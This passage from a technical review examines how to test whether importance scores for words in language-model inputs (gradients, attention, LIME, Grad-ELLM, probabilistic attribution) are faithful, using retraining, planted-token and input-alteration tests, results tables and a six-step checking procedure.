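Their gradient norm runs over the vocabulary entries at each position, so it differs slightly from the norm over embedding dimensions. No score is best in every case. On sentence pairs, integrated gradients do worse than random masking for the LSTM but best of all the scores for RoBERTa. Attention does well in the LSTMs, which seems to contradict some of the 2019 results, but the experiments test different things. Retraining tests whether the words with high attention are useful to a newly trained model. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran a similar test when they gave the LSTM's attention weights to a context-free classifier.

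That is also the main limitation of the test, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. It evaluates a score for an architecture and a task, so it can't show whether an explanation of a particular deployed model is right. It also takes a new round of training for every masking step, which is hard to do with a large language model. The masks can also leak the correct label. Since the scores explain that label, "bad" tends to disappear from negative reviews and stay in positive ones, so a visible "bad" becomes a sign of a positive review. According to Madsen and colleagues, leakage can make a score look less faithful than it is, but never more.

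*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) removes the need for repeated training. The model learns its task from partly masked texts, so the masked texts used in the test should resemble its training data, and a separate check confirms that each one does. One can then run the recursive test on a single model, provided it was fine-tuned this way beforehand.

### Planting a known answer

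Bastings and colleagues test scores without removing words. They add the artificial tokens described with the gradient scores to copies of real texts, and label the copies by a fixed rule. Including these copies makes the training set 20% larger. On new texts where only the tokens revealed the label, every model trained this way was right at least 99.7% of the time.

The results with a single token don't hold for rules that involve two. In one rule, a token indicates the label only if a second special token is also present. In the other, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first. Bastings and colleagues also scattered some of the special tokens through ordinary texts, so that one token was not a clue by itself. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method put in the top one or two places on long film reviews.

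| Model and score | Single token | Token plus context token | Order of two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

For the LSTM, all three scores are perfect with one token. With two, the gradient norm finds about half of the planted tokens, and gradient times input finds even fewer under the rule with a context token. The one-token test alone would not have revealed these errors.

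This is the only test of the three kinds in which the right answer is known in advance. However, that answer may hold only for the planted rule, since a model may work very differently on texts without the artificial tokens, as Madsen and colleagues point out. They still consider it the most valid alternative to their own retraining test. The two tests also rank methods differently. On short reviews, the gradient norm clearly beat integrated gradients at finding planted tokens in BERT, but integrated gradients did better in the retraining test with RoBERTa. The models differ, and so do the tasks, since the first test requires finding one decisive token and the second requires finding all the words that carry some evidence.

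### Rankings for models that generate text

Decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right, are usually too large to retrain for a test, so the evaluations of 2026 go back to altering the input. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan identify a fault in an existing "soft" test, which keeps each word's embedding with a probability equal to its importance score, sets it to zero otherwise, and measures how much the distribution over next tokens changes. A method that gives higher scores on average therefore keeps more words. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and gradients kept 21. Random scores did better on sufficiency (0.132 versus 0.087, where higher is better) only because they kept more of the text.

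Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For example, suppose the words in "I hate this film" have scores of 0.01, 0.81, 0.09 and 0.25. Keeping each word with a probability equal to its score keeps 29% of the words on average. With $\alpha=0.5$, the scores become 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5, which raises the average to 45% without changing the ranking. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve. For comprehensiveness, they remove words with these probabilities instead of keeping them.

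They also propose a new score, Grad-ELLM. In each layer it gives token $i$

$$H_i=\max\left(0,\ \lambda_i\,g\cdot v_i\right)$$

where $v_i$ is the token's value vector, $g$ is the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the attention output, and $\lambda_i$ is the match between query and key, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Contribution weights compare the value vector with the layer's own output. Grad-ELLM compares it with the gradient, so it takes account of what later layers do with the vector.

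The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on up to five datasets. "Fixed attention" means the model keeps the attention weights from the unaltered text. The conventional deletion and insertion tests remove or restore words in order of rank and record how often the predicted label differs from the original. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its value on a reference input, and value zeroing measures the effect of zeroing one token's representation at a time.

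| Score | Sufficiency (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, fixed attention (higher is better) | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.516 | 0.276 | 0.152 |
| Gradients | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.516 | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.523 | 0.265 | 0.144 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.511 | 0.245 | 0.153 |
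| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.526 | 0.266 | 0.142 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.532 | 0.286 | 0.150 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.175 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.466 | 0.231 | 0.213 |

Among the methods in the table, Grad-ELLM ranks first for comprehensiveness but beats only random scores with fixed attention or in the insertion test. Value zeroing ranks first for deletion and last for comprehensiveness. Grad-ELLM also ranked first for comprehensiveness in Mistral-7B and in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, though in Mistral it beat random scores only narrowly, by 0.520 to 0.499.

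Even Grad-ELLM's first place in Llama-3.1-8B depends heavily on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Grad-ELLM scored 2.40 there, while no method scored above 0.82 on any of the other four datasets. Without BoolQ, attention and value zeroing average 0.57, while DeepLIFT and Grad-ELLM average 0.55. Huang and Chan also gave their method an advantage by choosing the number of layers in Grad-ELLM separately for each model and dataset, using the same measures they report. Its speed advantage is clearer, since it took 0.32 seconds per review, compared with 45 seconds for value zeroing.

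All the methods generally beat random scores only when more than half of the words were kept (for sufficiency) or removed (for comprehensiveness). Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the wrong words highest or whether the models need a lot of context to do the task at all.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, extend the idea of averaging over replacements to whole responses. Their score for prompt token $i$ compares the probability of the response $r$ given the real prompt $x$ with its average over all possible tokens at that position:

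$$A_i=\log\frac{p(r\mid x)}{\sum_v p(r\mid x_{i\to v})\,p(v\mid x_{\setminus i})}$$

The language model under study also supplies the likelihoods of the replacements. It predicts only from left to right, but Bayes' rule lets us compute the likelihood of $v$ given the text on both sides. This is proportional to the probability of $v$ after the earlier tokens times the probability of the later tokens once $v$ is in place.

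A negative score means the response would be more probable with a typical replacement. When a prompt began with "Passage", Llama 3.2 1B gave a muddled answer about the launch of a space probe, and the second half of "Passage" had a negative score. The model gave a higher probability to an ending that would have made the word resemble "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the word to "Sentence", the answer became coherent. This check is unusually direct because they tested a change based on the score.

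They compared the score with five others, including gradient times input, LIME and leave-one-out, on six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They report that it matched or beat the other methods in most cases. They don't rank the methods overall, and seven prompts would be too few for a fine ranking. Their deletion test also replaces tokens instead of deleting them, which suits a score built on replacement. The choice of replacement also affected the results for Jacobian Scopes. Computing the sum over the whole vocabulary can take hours of GPU time for one prompt, although limiting it to likely tokens would probably help as much as it did for Kim and colleagues.

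### Agreement with other scores and with people

An easier check is whether two scores agree. Madsen and colleagues object that if neither score is known to be faithful, their agreement is not evidence that either one is. In the sentiment example with frozen embeddings, the deviation score and the vector's length agreed on "film", and both were wrong. Gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero agree in BERT for a mathematical reason unrelated to their quality. Disagreement is slightly more useful, because two contradictory answers to the same question can't both be right, but it doesn't show which one is wrong.

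Agreement with people measures a score's plausibility, not its faithfulness to the model. When a model relies on a planted token, a faithful score must rank that token first, though no reader would mark it as evidence. On ordinary sentence pairs, Basu and Chakraborty measured the correlation between each explanation's win rate and its overlap with human-marked words in three language models. All the correlations were below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 texts per model, they could have missed a weak relation, but a strong one is unlikely.

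### Faithful to which changes?

Since the answer depends on how one alters the text, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes making the alteration part of the definition. Madsen and colleagues call an attribution method faithful with respect to a model, a stated family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$ if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement, meaning that the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance:

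$$\left|\Delta s-\widehat{\Delta s}\right|\le\xi$$

Here $\Delta s$ is the observed change in the output and $\widehat{\Delta s}$ is the change that the scores imply. The other condition, validity, requires that training prepared the model for the altered inputs. Inputs altered with zero vectors, random tokens or arbitrary masks usually don't meet this condition.

For "terrible, awful film", leave-one-out scores exactly match the effect of removing one word, by definition. Adding the scores of the two adjectives predicts a drop of 0.04 when both are removed, but the true drop is 0.47. The scores are therefore faithful for single removals but not for pairs, unless one accepts a tolerance of 0.43. Similarly, one cannot say whether attention is faithful in Llama 3.2 without specifying whether words are deleted or replaced.

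Most existing models would fail the validity condition, including those in nearly all the experiments described so far. Madsen and colleagues meet it by training their own language model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked tokens, so that a mask already stands for missing information. This training doesn't remove redundancy between words, so the family of interventions still has to include groups of words to measure how much those groups matter.

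### Choosing and checking a score

These tests suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to use an importance score on a particular model.

1. State the output, the change and the acceptable error. "How much does the score for 'negative' fall if I delete this word?" and "How much does it fall if a more typical word stands here?" can have different answers.

2. Consider making the change directly. Someone who suspects that a classifier treats "film" as harsher than "movie" can swap the two words in a few hundred reviews and look at the outputs. For a 20-word text, removing every word and every pair of words takes only 210 runs in addition to the original.

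3. If that takes too much computation, choose several candidate scores that can depend on the task. Fix the details before testing, such as the baseline and the way of reducing a gradient to one number, since these can matter as much as the choice of method.

4. Test the candidates on the model, prompt and kind of text in question. A different prompt cut the win rate of GPT-2's attention weights on short reviews from 72.7% to 43.4%. Remove the same number of words for every method, compare the results with random sets of that size, and use at least two ways of removing words, as Basu and Chakraborty recommend. Recomputing the scores after each removal helps to expose redundant words.

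5. If fine-tuning is possible, plant rules with one token and with two, confirm that the model has learned them, and see which scores find the tokens.

6. Use the score only for the kind of change on which it did well. A score that passes with deletion and fails with replacement may be good enough for deciding which parts of a long prompt to cut, but it is a poor guide for a writer who wants to know which word to change.
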